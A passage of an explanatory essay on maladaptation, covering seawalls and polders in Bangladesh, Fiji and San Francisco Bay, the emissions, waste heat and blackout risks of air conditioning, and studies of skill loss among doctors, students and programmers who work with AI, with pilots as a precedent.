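Planners in the bay already face a choice of this kind on Highway 37, which crosses the Napa–Sonoma shore. Putting the road on a levee would cost about $650 million, while a causeway that let the tides pass underneath would cost $2.2 to $2.5 billion. The saving in construction costs is much larger than the levee's $293 million of net damage, but that damage is from one flood at the highest tide of the year, and such floods could happen repeatedly. On the other hand, the damage figure assumes two metres of sea-level rise, well above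 the 30 to 104 centimetres that scientists consider likely by 2100. The case for the causeway depends heavily on how far ahead the planners look. The study also assumed that today's buildings would stay as they are, so it left out any levee effect behind the new walls.

Smaller and cheaper walls have gone wrong in other ways. In *Dam(n) seawalls*, Piggott-McKellar and Nunn found that poor design and construction had caused seawalls in Fiji to trap water on the landward side and fail to protect communities from the sea. RNZ's *Solving the climate adaptations that can make problems worse* describes the same result on the Fijian island of Vanua Levu, where United States aid paid for the wall. The barriers in the Ghanaian fishing village worked, but the villagers lost their homes to a developer.

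Seawalls on many small islands move erosion along the shore or make it worse, and often collapse soon after construction, according to *Maladaptive diffusion?*. Communities still keep building them. Nunn, Klöck and Duvat suggest in *Seawalls as maladaptations along island coasts* (2021) that this may be because islanders judge seawalls by how well they work in cities and wealthier countries, where governments can pay for better ones. The researchers are most critical of walls outside towns, where there is less property to protect.

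### What the defences save

The Bangladeshi embankments have prevented a great deal of flooding. Adnan, Haque and Hall (2019), in *Have coastal embankments reduced flooding in Bangladesh?*, used satellite images to measure floods in the south-west between 1988 and 2012, then modelled what would have happened without the embankments. In 1998, when high rivers met the tide, the modelled flood covered 27 per cent of the area with the embankments and 79 per cent without them. In 2007, several embankments failed during Cyclone Sidr and the storm surge covered 25 per cent of the area. It would have covered about 18 per cent if they had all held and 35 per cent if they had never been built.

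In an ordinary year, however, the polders made flooding from rain worse. Sinking land and bad drainage increased the average area under rainwater by 6.5 percentage points. By area, the flooding prevented in 1998 equaled about eight years of this extra rain flooding. But area is a crude measure, because rainwater tends to collect in shallow hollows, and about half of the affected land consists of fish and shrimp ponds, which rainwater does not necessarily harm, while a surge of salt water can kill people and ruin fields.

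The model probably overstates how much the embankments reduced flooding. Adnan and colleagues allowed for a small amount of subsidence when they simulated the 1998 flood, but did not add the silt that would have built up over nearly 40 years without the polders. That silt would have raised the land, and the river and tide might have covered much less than 79 per cent. But without the polders, people would also have faced regular flooding during those years and grown less rice. The polders helped to feed a poor and crowded country, and any estimate of their harm has to weigh that benefit against the later losses.

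The Netherlands has the best record of living behind dikes. After a North Sea storm killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953, the country built the Delta Works, a system of dams, dikes and storm barriers, and it has had no comparable disaster since. The levee effect is very large there, because much of the population and economy sits on land that would flood without the defences. But the Dutch have kept the yearly chance of flooding low enough to make this worthwhile, and they can afford the upkeep.

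Other countries cannot count on the same result. In *Trends in flood risk management in deltas*, Wesselink, Wester and Zegwaard compare six deltas, including the Dutch and Bangladeshi ones, and find that a society's culture, physical setting and history shape how it manages floods. A country with less money or weaker institutions may build the same dikes but fail to maintain them. Even the Dutch no longer rely on walls alone, and are adapting some suburbs so that rivers can flood them in a controlled way.

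Walls account for only some of the lives saved from floods. In Bangladesh, flood death rates have fallen over the decades, and the country recorded 147 deaths in the 2017 floods, which put almost half of it under water. Better forecasts, warnings and education explain much of that. Unlike levees, these measures help people survive floods without encouraging others to move into flood-prone areas.

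The IPCC accepts that seawalls work in the short term but warns with high confidence that they can cause lock-in and increase exposure in the long term unless they are part of a long-term adaptive plan. For a town behind a levee, such a plan might limit new building, set aside money for repairs and keep evacuation routes open. A plan for a bay would have to cover the whole shore, and Hummel and colleagues note that San Francisco Bay has no body that coordinates local projects this way.

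Communities can also use the time a wall gives them to plan a move. At Navunievu in Fiji, the sea destroyed one wall built after erosion began in the 1970s and another built in the 1990s, according to the Royal Geographical Society of Queensland. The villagers then made a rule that every new house must be built upslope, so the whole village will move uphill over a few decades. Nunn, King and colleagues (2026) combined old written accounts with villagers' memories in Ra Province, in the north-east of Fiji's largest island, and found that many coastal settlements had moved inland as the shore retreated. They argue that treating relocation as rare and necessarily expensive could weaken communities that have long managed it themselves.

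On crowded atoll islands where people have nowhere to move and walls already line much of the shore, the best remaining option may be to build better walls. Earlier walls may have helped create that situation, but refusing to protect the people who live there now would make no sense.

### Who gains, and whether the harm is an accident

Shah and colleagues reject the IPCC's view that maladaptation is usually unintended. They think calling the harm a side effect protects the people responsible. Planners define adaptation by its purpose, which is to reduce harm to a chosen group, so any damage to other people counts as a side effect, however predictable. Planners therefore overlook different harms depending on whom they set out to serve. Shah and colleagues add that colonialism, racism and capitalism give some groups far more say than others, so the same groups keep being harmed.

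They advise researchers to stop arguing about intention altogether, and they do not accuse planners of wanting to hurt anyone. Their advice draws partly on American civil rights law, under which communities that had plainly received more than their share of pollution often lost in court because they could not prove intentional discrimination.

In Louisiana, levees protect farmland but keep river sediment from the wetlands that shelter the coast. Oil and gas works have broken up the wetlands further since the 1930s. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the state drew up a coastal plan, which now lists 77 projects. Shah and colleagues cite research showing that the modelling and the choice of projects favoured the oil and gas industry and other powerful interests, and that the plan shifted vulnerability onto some marginalised groups.

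Evidence from Bangladesh supports the claim that planners could have foreseen the damage. Jonathan Gilligan, who worked on the Polder 32 study, told Vanderbilt University that engineers in Calcutta had predicted exactly this effect in the 1920s and 1930s. That knowledge had disappeared by the time construction began, or officials ignored it. If it had disappeared, better records and wider consultation might have prevented the mistake, as the IPCC's advice on planning implies, but more information would have changed little if officials knew and went ahead.

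The claim about who gains fits the Ghanaian village, and also Beel Pakhimara if smallholders there did go unpaid while larger landowners received money. Colonial power also helped to expose some Fijians to the sea. Nunn and colleagues report that most people in Ra left their inland settlements in the early nineteenth century, often under the influence of missionaries and newly Christian chiefs, and that colonial officials later encouraged such moves too. The claim fits the polders less well, because they brought food and safety to many poor farmers for decades, and much of the later harm fell on the same communities. In San Francisco Bay, walls in the Santa Clara Valley can push costly floods onto its neighbours, but with two metres of sea-level rise, almost any wall the neighbours build would also increase damage in the valley. Unequal power helps to explain who receives compensation and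 whose land is flooded, but a wall can raise later losses even for the people who built it.

The dispute has practical consequences for the polders. In 2013 the World Bank committed $400 million to raising the embankments on 17 of them, and Polder 32 was among the first to get higher walls. Abdul Hannan, the Bangladesh Water Development Board's top engineer in the region, saw no need to raise the land and said farmers were not asking for it. In 2018, three years after Auerbach and colleagues had published their findings, the authorities still had no specific plan to let silt into Polder 32. Given those findings, officials can't call a further loss of height unforeseen, whatever the original builders knew.

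## Air conditioning as protection and as a source of risk

Air conditioning protects people from heat very well on most days but, like a levee, gives no protection once it fails. It also heats the air outside and often runs on electricity from fossil fuels. Viguié, Lemonsu and colleagues (2020), in *Early adaptation to heat waves and future reduction of air-conditioning energy use*, therefore treat reliance on individual units as a typical case of maladaptation risk. But air conditioning also saves many lives, and the size of each harm depends on how the cooling is supplied.

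### Fewer deaths on hot days

The effect of a hot day on deaths in the United States fell by 75 per cent over the twentieth century. Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, found this by comparing monthly death rates in each state with the number of days averaging above 80°F (about 27°C). Almost the entire fall came after 1960, as air conditioning spread through American homes, and they concluded that air conditioning explains essentially all of it.

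Access to electricity and health care also improved as air conditioning spread, but in an early draft, Barreca and colleagues reported that these improvements seemed to make no difference to deaths on extremely hot days. In a 2015 draft, they estimated that about 14,000 fewer people die each year than if heat were still as deadly as before 1960. This estimate is less certain than one from an experiment, because states where air conditioning spread quickly may also have been changing in ways the team did not measure. Still, cooling a bedroom is an obvious way to prevent heat deaths, and places without cooling have suffered badly. In 2003, a heat wave killed about 5,000 people in Paris, where few homes had air conditioning.

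### Emissions from electricity and refrigerants

Cooling buildings takes about 2,900 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year, according to *Cooling a hotter world* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is 50 per cent more than in 2015 and exceeds the European Union's total electricity demand. Our World in Data's *Air conditioning causes around 3% of greenhouse gas emissions* reports an IEA estimate that this use caused about 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022, or 2.7 per cent of the world's emissions from fossil fuels and industry. Heating buildings and water causes about four times as much. The International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR) has a higher estimate for air conditioning, 5 per cent of energy-related carbon dioxide.

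Air conditioners also contain refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat out of a room. If they leak, some can warm the planet thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The IEA's *Space cooling* notes that governments agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol to cut the production and use of hydrofluorocarbons, a common family of refrigerants, by more than 80 per cent by 2047.

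As with Melbourne's desalination plant, the user of an air conditioner benefits while everyone shares the damage from the emissions. The IEA expects cooling to need another 1,600 terawatt-hours a year by 2035 under current policies. If strong El Niño events brought extreme heat every three years, demand would rise by a further 700 terawatt-hours. But only about 40 per cent of the world's people have access to air conditioning, while more than 80 per cent need cooling for at least part of the year. Much of the growth will therefore come from people in hot countries gaining the protection that Americans gained after 1960.

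### Waste heat in Paris and Phoenix

An air conditioner expels the heat it removes from a building, plus the heat from its own electricity use. This heat warms city streets mostly at night. The machines expel more heat during the day, but the heat they expel at night mixes into a much shallower layer of air.

*How much can air conditioning increase air temperatures* (de Munck, Pigeon and colleagues, 2013) simulated six days of the 2003 heat wave in Paris. In the simulation, the city's existing cooling systems, some of which evaporate water or discharge heat into the Seine, warmed the streets by 0.5°C. When the researchers replaced all the systems with machines that blow out hot, dry air, the warming reached 1°C. Doubling the waste heat from those machines raised it to 2°C.

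Viguié and colleagues modelled a more extreme case, in which every building in Paris in 2100 was cooled to 23°C. After nine days of heat like that of 2003, air conditioning had made some streets as much as 2.4°C warmer at 4 a.m. *Anthropogenic heating of the urban environment due to air conditioning* (2014) describes a simulation of Phoenix, Arizona, in which air conditioning raised night temperatures by more than 1°C in some places and had almost no effect by day.

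The estimates differ partly because some researchers average over a whole city and others look at the worst streets at the worst hour. According to Science Feedback (2026), the French weather service and the research agency CNRS put the local effect at 0.25 to 2°C for a 2003-style heat wave in today's Paris.

For most people, the harm is smaller than the peak temperatures suggest. Viguié and colleagues also counted the hours of strong heat stress, when temperature, humidity and sunlight together feel hotter than 32°C. If Paris had no air conditioning, an average heat-wave day late this century would have about 7.5 such hours indoors and almost 15 outdoors in the shade. Cooling every building would remove the indoor hours and add about 20 minutes outdoors. The extra heat would affect people who work outside and households that can't afford an air conditioner, whose nights would get hotter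 because their neighbours had one.

### A blackout during a heat wave

Waste heat from air conditioners makes a hot night somewhat worse, but during a power failure air conditioning gives no protection at all. In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023) modelled citywide blackouts in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, using a severe five-day heat wave that each city had experienced between 1980 and 2009. The Phoenix heat wave lasted from 20 to 24 July 2006, with temperatures between 32 and 45°C.

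In the model, every home loses power for 48 hours. Power then returns over the next 72 hours, starting with homes nearest to substations. Residents stay at home throughout and open their windows whenever that would cool the room.

| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with central air conditioning | 94% | 53% | 99% |
| Average temperature people experience, power on | 25.9°C | 25.3°C | 26.3°C |
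| Average temperature people experience, blackout | 28.1°C | 26.9°C | 32.7°C |
| Heat deaths, power on | 2 | 107 | 19 |
| Heat deaths, blackout | 6 | 221 | about 13,250 |
| Emergency visits, power on | 76 | no estimate | 260 |
| Emergency visits, blackout | about 12,540 | no estimate | about 816,570 |

The blackout multiplies deaths in Phoenix by about 700, killing almost 1 per cent of the population. (The paper's text gives the increase as 700 per cent, which does not match its death rates.) More than half the city would need emergency care, but its emergency departments have fewer than 3,000 beds.

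The temperatures are more reliable than the death toll. Stone and colleagues had no published curve linking deaths to indoor heat, only curves based on outdoor temperature. For each resident, they estimated the outdoor temperature that would have caused the same heat exposure with the power on, then used it to look up the risk of death. But because air conditioning keeps a home near 24°C even on a very hot day, a rise of a few degrees indoors corresponds to an enormous rise in the outdoor figure.

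The estimate of 13,250 deaths goes far beyond the study's evidence. The study's curve for Phoenix covers outdoor temperatures from 33.3 to 40.6°C, with deaths rising by about 5.5 per cent for each extra degree. An American city of this size would normally have roughly 13,250 deaths in a year, so that many in five days means a death rate some 70 times higher than usual. By a rough calculation at 5.5 per cent a degree, the outdoor temperature would have to be about 80°C above the bottom of that range to produce such a rate. The study's calculation varies between residents, but it clearly relies on temperatures that no city has ever had, so 13,250 should not be read as a forecast.

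Stone and colleagues compare their result with deaths among homeless people in the Phoenix area. In 2021, heat killed 130 out of about 8,200, or 1.6 per cent. As they acknowledge, that figure covers a whole warm season, and homeless people may differ from other residents in health and in how used they are to heat. A toll of 0.9 per cent across the whole city in five days looks high when 1.6 per cent of a vulnerable group died over months with little access to cooling.

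The model also leaves out actions that would save lives. Many people would drive somewhere cooler if the blackout were local, and officials could evacuate the frail or bring in generators. On the other hand, the death curves come from periods when hospitals had power and could treat most of the people who needed care. None of the three cities has had a blackout and heat wave as severe as the modelled ones. But the number of major US blackouts more than doubled between 2015–16 and 2020–21, and the typical blackout affecting at least a million customers has lasted about five days.

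Even an accurate death toll would not show that air conditioning had left Phoenix worse off. A blackout leaves residents about as exposed to the heat as if they had never owned air conditioners. The model therefore implies that air conditioning prevents a disaster in every heat wave in which the power stays on. Air conditioning makes people more vulnerable than they would be without it only if it has also changed something else.

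Air conditioning may have drawn more people to the desert, as a levee draws people to a flood plain. It also strains the grid when a failure would do the most harm. Cooling uses about 10 per cent of the world's electricity over a year but accounts for 30 per cent of peak demand, according to the IEA. People who rely on air conditioning may also have lost other ways of coping with heat.

### Whether cooling displaces other protection

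The body adjusts to heat over days or weeks, for instance by sweating sooner. People who spend the summer in cooled rooms may adjust less, and would then suffer more in a blackout than people who had never had air conditioning. The evidence for this is indirect. *Heat Waves in the United States*, which covers 43 communities, reports that the risk of death depends partly on when in the season a heat wave comes. That could be because people get used to heat as the summer goes on, or because the frailest die in the first hot spell. Neither explanation shows that air conditioning has weakened anyone's tolerance to heat.

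Reflective roofs and street trees can also protect people during a blackout. When Stone and colleagues reran their simulation of the Phoenix blackout with highly reflective roofs on every building, projected deaths fell by 66 per cent. Shading half of the area of most roads with trees cut projected deaths by 27 per cent. These percentages come from the same stretched curves as the death toll, but both measures would plausibly reduce deaths because they lower the temperature whether or not the grid is working.

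It is less clear that air conditioning has caused builders to neglect such measures. In Hürriyet Daily News' *French aversion to air conditioning melts as homes sizzle*, the urban planner Clément Gaillard complains of French buildings with large windows and fairly new homes whose insulation works in winter but not in summer. But only 5 per cent of French households had air conditioning in 2005 and 13 per cent in 2016, so cheap cooling probably does not explain why developers built the homes this way. It may explain some glass-walled offices. Where builders do come to count on air conditioning, the effect will last, since a building's shape, orientation and insulation can affect its need for cooling for generations.

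Cities also can't easily go back to doing without air conditioning. Viguié and colleagues tested an ambitious programme for Paris that turned a tenth of the city into new parks, gave almost every building strict insulation and reflective surfaces, and advised people to set thermostats higher. Without air conditioning, these measures cut the time people spent under strong heat stress indoors by only about an hour and a half a day, leaving about six hours. During a heat wave, the parks would also need 12.2 million cubic metres of water a day, about five times the whole Paris region's daily use of drinking water in 2009.

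The same measures worked much better alongside air conditioning. They reduced its energy use by about 60 per cent and cooled the streets by more than the air conditioners warmed them. Most of the energy saving came from setting thermostats to 28°C at home and 26°C in offices instead of 23°C everywhere. The parks cooled the streets but reduced energy use by only 2 per cent.

### The French dispute, and changing the supply

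French politicians argued over air conditioning during heat waves in both 2025 and 2026. In late June 2025, as heat closed 1,800 schools, the far-right leader Marine Le Pen said "Air conditioning saves lives" and promised to install it across the country (KPBS, 2025). Marine Tondelier, the leader of the Greens, accepted it in schools and hospitals but said it should not be the only solution. The minister for ecological transition, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, called air conditioning an "inadequate adaptation" (Goury-Laffont, 2025, *French government pours cold water on Le Pen’s air conditioning push*).

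On 24 June 2026, France had its hottest day since measurements began in 1947. Le Pen again called for air conditioning for all, and her hard-left rival Jean-Luc Mélenchon called it "a false solution that makes the problem worse" and demanded better insulation. The European Commission stayed neutral, according to Euronews' *Neither pro nor con* (2026). Karine Bidart, director of Paris's climate agency, has described the spread of home air conditioners as "catastrophic mis-adaptation", Seed Daily reported.

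Mélenchon's objection is weak if he means emissions. Nuclear power stations produced almost 70 per cent of French electricity in 2025. François Gemenne, an expert with the IPCC, says that air conditioning is therefore not an environmental problem in France today, although eight in ten French people consider it environmentally unfriendly. Cooling could use 32 terawatt-hours a year by 2035, according to a statement published by the campaign group Sauvons le Climat. That is about 7 per cent of France's current electricity consumption and roughly half of what electric heating used in 2020.

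The same machine would cause far more emissions on a grid that burns coal. If that grid switched to clean power, most of the harm would disappear without anyone giving up cooling. So a response can stop being maladaptive, at least in this respect, when its energy supply changes. In their early draft, Barreca and colleagues expected air conditioning to speed up climate change because fossil fuels were the cheapest energy source. That reasoning no longer holds wherever clean power becomes cheaper.

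Better machines also help. The most efficient models on sale use less than half as much electricity as the average new unit for the same cooling, and the Kigali Amendment should remove most of the worst refrigerants. But efficiency alone has not been enough so far. Electricity use for cooling rose by half over roughly the decade in which the average new unit became about 20 per cent more efficient.

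Air conditioners heat the streets just as much when they run on clean electricity, such as nuclear power. Cities can avoid this by releasing the heat elsewhere. In one of de Munck and colleagues' scenarios, Paris meets all its cooling needs through shared networks that release no heat into the air, like those that already discharge into the Seine. Dubai and Singapore have built large district cooling systems, which can also store cold to reduce peak demand. These systems are a reason to oppose Le Pen's plan if it means giving every home its own unit, but not to oppose cooling every home. Insulation alone, as Mélenchon proposes, would still leave Parisians dangerously hot indoors for many hours.

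The electricity also has to be available on the hottest days. In Viguié and colleagues' simulation, cooling all of Paris only during heat waves adds 2.4 per cent to the yearly electricity use of the region's homes and offices, but on a heat-wave day it adds the equivalent of 81 per cent of their average daily use. The Direction générale du Trésor, part of the French economy ministry, says heat waves kill between 1,000 and 7,000 people a year in France. It supports a measured roll-out of air conditioning but considers a massive one unsustainable in the short term.

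A larger grid can still fail, so a city that depends on cooling needs some cooling that works without the grid. Stone and colleagues most urgently recommend building many more cooling centres, the public buildings where people can escape the heat, and giving them backup power. The centres in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix would probably hold no more than 1 to 2 per cent of each city's residents.

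## Loss of skill among doctors, students and programmers who use AI

Researchers have only indirect evidence that people who spend their summers in air conditioning cope less well with heat. They have tested the effects of AI more directly, by measuring how well doctors, students and programmers work once the AI is off.

People can do badly without AI for different reasons. Some have grown used to help, so they pay less attention or give up sooner when it is missing. Some experts have lost a skill through lack of practice. Some learners never gained the skill, because the AI did the part of the work that would have taught them. Only the last two cases are deskilling, which means losing a skill or failing to acquire it. Lapses of attention may pass within days. An expert who is out of practice can often recover with some retraining, but someone who never learned has to start from the beginning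 and needs a teacher who still has the skill.

The same person can be an expert at one task and a learner at another. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives the example of a professional who starts using an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). The paper also distinguishes performance, which is how well people do while they practise, from learning, which is what they can still do later and under different conditions. AI can raise performance while reducing learning, and a company that looks only at its staff's output won't notice that they are learning less.

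### Experienced doctors at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer.

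Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The system analyses the video and marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations by the same 19 doctors in the three months before the AI arrived and on AI-free days in the three months afterwards.

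In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

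Nobody assigned the doctors to AI at random, so something else that changed that winter could explain the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

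The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more often male, which raises it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before. But they did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination, or how long the doctors had spent looking.

Much of the fall came from doctors who had been finding an unusually high number of adenomas. One clinic's detection rate fell by 12 percentage points from almost 40 per cent. The rate for the five women doctors in the study fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that chance could explain. Groups with very high scores tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has changed, because luck contributed to the first result. The number of advanced adenomas found, the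 most dangerous kind, stayed the same.

When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the rate before the AI arrived, although that gap could be chance. If the AI works and the doctors had only become worse at working without it, detection with AI should have matched or beaten the old rate. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI. So would a general slackening of attention, which AI might cause. The figure therefore does not rule out an effect of AI, but it makes simple loss of unaided skill a less convincing explanation.

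Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues provides some support for this, since doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking growths.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, skill reallocation, in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may scan each image less closely and put the effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. This is plausible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else.

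### Later trials of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

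| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are adenoma detection rates. The Norwegian figures are the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, of any type. The AI clearly helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on. Their rate was also higher in the last phase than in the first, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. Neither group became measurably better or worse at working alone.

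The Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a modest loss. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards could plausibly have been from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher than at the start. The Polish study found a fall larger than this range allows, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation harder to accept. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed for three years a hospital that installed AI in half its examination units. Detection without AI did not decline, even though the hospital used AI throughout, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving.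 They might have improved faster without AI, since other kinds of learning over three years could hide a small loss of skill.

Experienced doctors who use AI on some days may do worse on the days they work without it, but no colonoscopy study has shown a lasting loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses, and want trials to test them.

### What AI adds while it is on

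Any loss of skill has to be weighed against the growths that doctors find with AI and would otherwise miss. In the largest test, the US Veterans Health Administration installed AI at 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others. Doctors with high and low starting rates gained about equally.

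Budzyń and colleagues had suggested that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI. The same doctors often worked both with and without AI in those trials, so it might have looked better partly because using it had made their unaided work worse. This cannot explain the veterans' result, because the comparison facilities had no AI.

Finding more adenomas may not prevent many cancers. *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (ACP Gastroenterology, 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials that found more adenomas with AI but no more of the advanced growths most likely to become cancer. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites another pooled estimate, in which detection of advanced growths rose slightly, from 11.5 to 12.7 per cent. It notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths, and that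 doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps. *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* (GI & Hepatology News) describes a trial in which AI did not improve detection in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer.

Even if AI caused the whole of the Polish decline, a rough calculation suggests it would have to be off about 45 per cent of the time before patients as a whole were worse off. Having AI raised detection by about 5 percentage points at the veterans' hospitals, and the Polish doctors' detection fell by 6 points on days without it. Detection was much higher at the veterans' hospitals to begin with, so comparing proportional changes instead gives about 30 per cent. Outages should be far rarer than that. The calculation would fail if relying on AI also lowered detection on the days it was on,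 as may have happened in Poland, but there is no sign of this at the veterans' hospitals.

### Students and programmers who practise with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have run randomised experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, the students solved practice problems on material they had already covered in class, and then worked without help. Some practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which either resembled ordinary ChatGPT or had instructions meant to protect learning, such as giving hints instead of answers.

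Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent lower once it was taken away. Bastani and colleagues found that they had used it as a crutch. Students with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher in practice, and the later harm largely disappeared, but they ended up only roughly level with classmates who had never had a chatbot. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would think that both tools had taught the students a great deal.

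In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults who already programmed. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar library for running several operations at once. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution to either task. All the developers then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library's concepts.

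The developers with AI scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz, which Shen and Tamkin equate to two grades, and were not significantly faster on average. Some spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which seems to be how they learned. The researchers watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

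| How participants used the AI | Quiz score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand the result | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for explanations along with the code | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 min |
| Handed over the whole task | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 min |

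Only 26 people used the AI, so each row of the table describes just a few of them. They also chose how to work, and those who asked for explanations may already have been the most curious or able. The table suggests how people might use AI and still learn, but the experiment did not test whether telling someone to ask more questions would raise their score.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the engineer Sean Goedecke complains that people are treating the trial as proof that AI makes them slower and dumber. The trial does not prove that, partly because the quiz came straight after the tasks and could not show whether the gap would last or whether the AI users would catch up on their next project. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as they could, which gives people a reason to delegate. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A better assistant would probably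 save more time, but it would also leave users with fewer errors to learn from.

Part of the harm in such experiments may come from lost patience. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's results in the short term, but when they then worked without it, they did significantly worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone. Adults do not lose the ability to read during an experiment, so reduced effort is the likelier explanation. Liu suggests that the AI had conditioned people to expect immediate answers. The effect might wear off quickly, but anyone who regularly gives up sooner will also learn less.

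Non-experimental evidence is thinner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined how people practise in an elite field and found that newer cohorts differ from older ones in a way consistent with practising with AI. The difference did not come from established users taking up AI or from differences in skill. The study does not claim that AI caused the difference.

Trainee doctors have done better than the students and programmers. The less experienced doctors in Norway were no worse after months with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies later, though the study included only six people. The difference may be that a chatbot can do a whole exercise for a student, while a trainee doctor still has to steer the camera and learns what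 a growth looks like from each mark on the screen. But the editorial published with the veterans' study warned that AI could be a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until the AI was removed, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

### What happened to airline pilots

Aviation has dealt with this problem for much longer. Autopilots have helped make flying very safe, but they leave pilots little practice at flying by hand. The danger became clear in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew raised the nose until the aircraft stalled and never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

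In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite pilots as a precedent. They rely on a 2016 simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, who found that airline pilots with less recent practice flew less accurately by hand. In an earlier experiment by Casner and colleagues, 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position or recognising that an instrument had failed.

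In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Later that year it issued a rule requiring airlines to train pilots by 2019 in manual flying under difficult conditions, including stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the situation the Air France crew had failed to handle.

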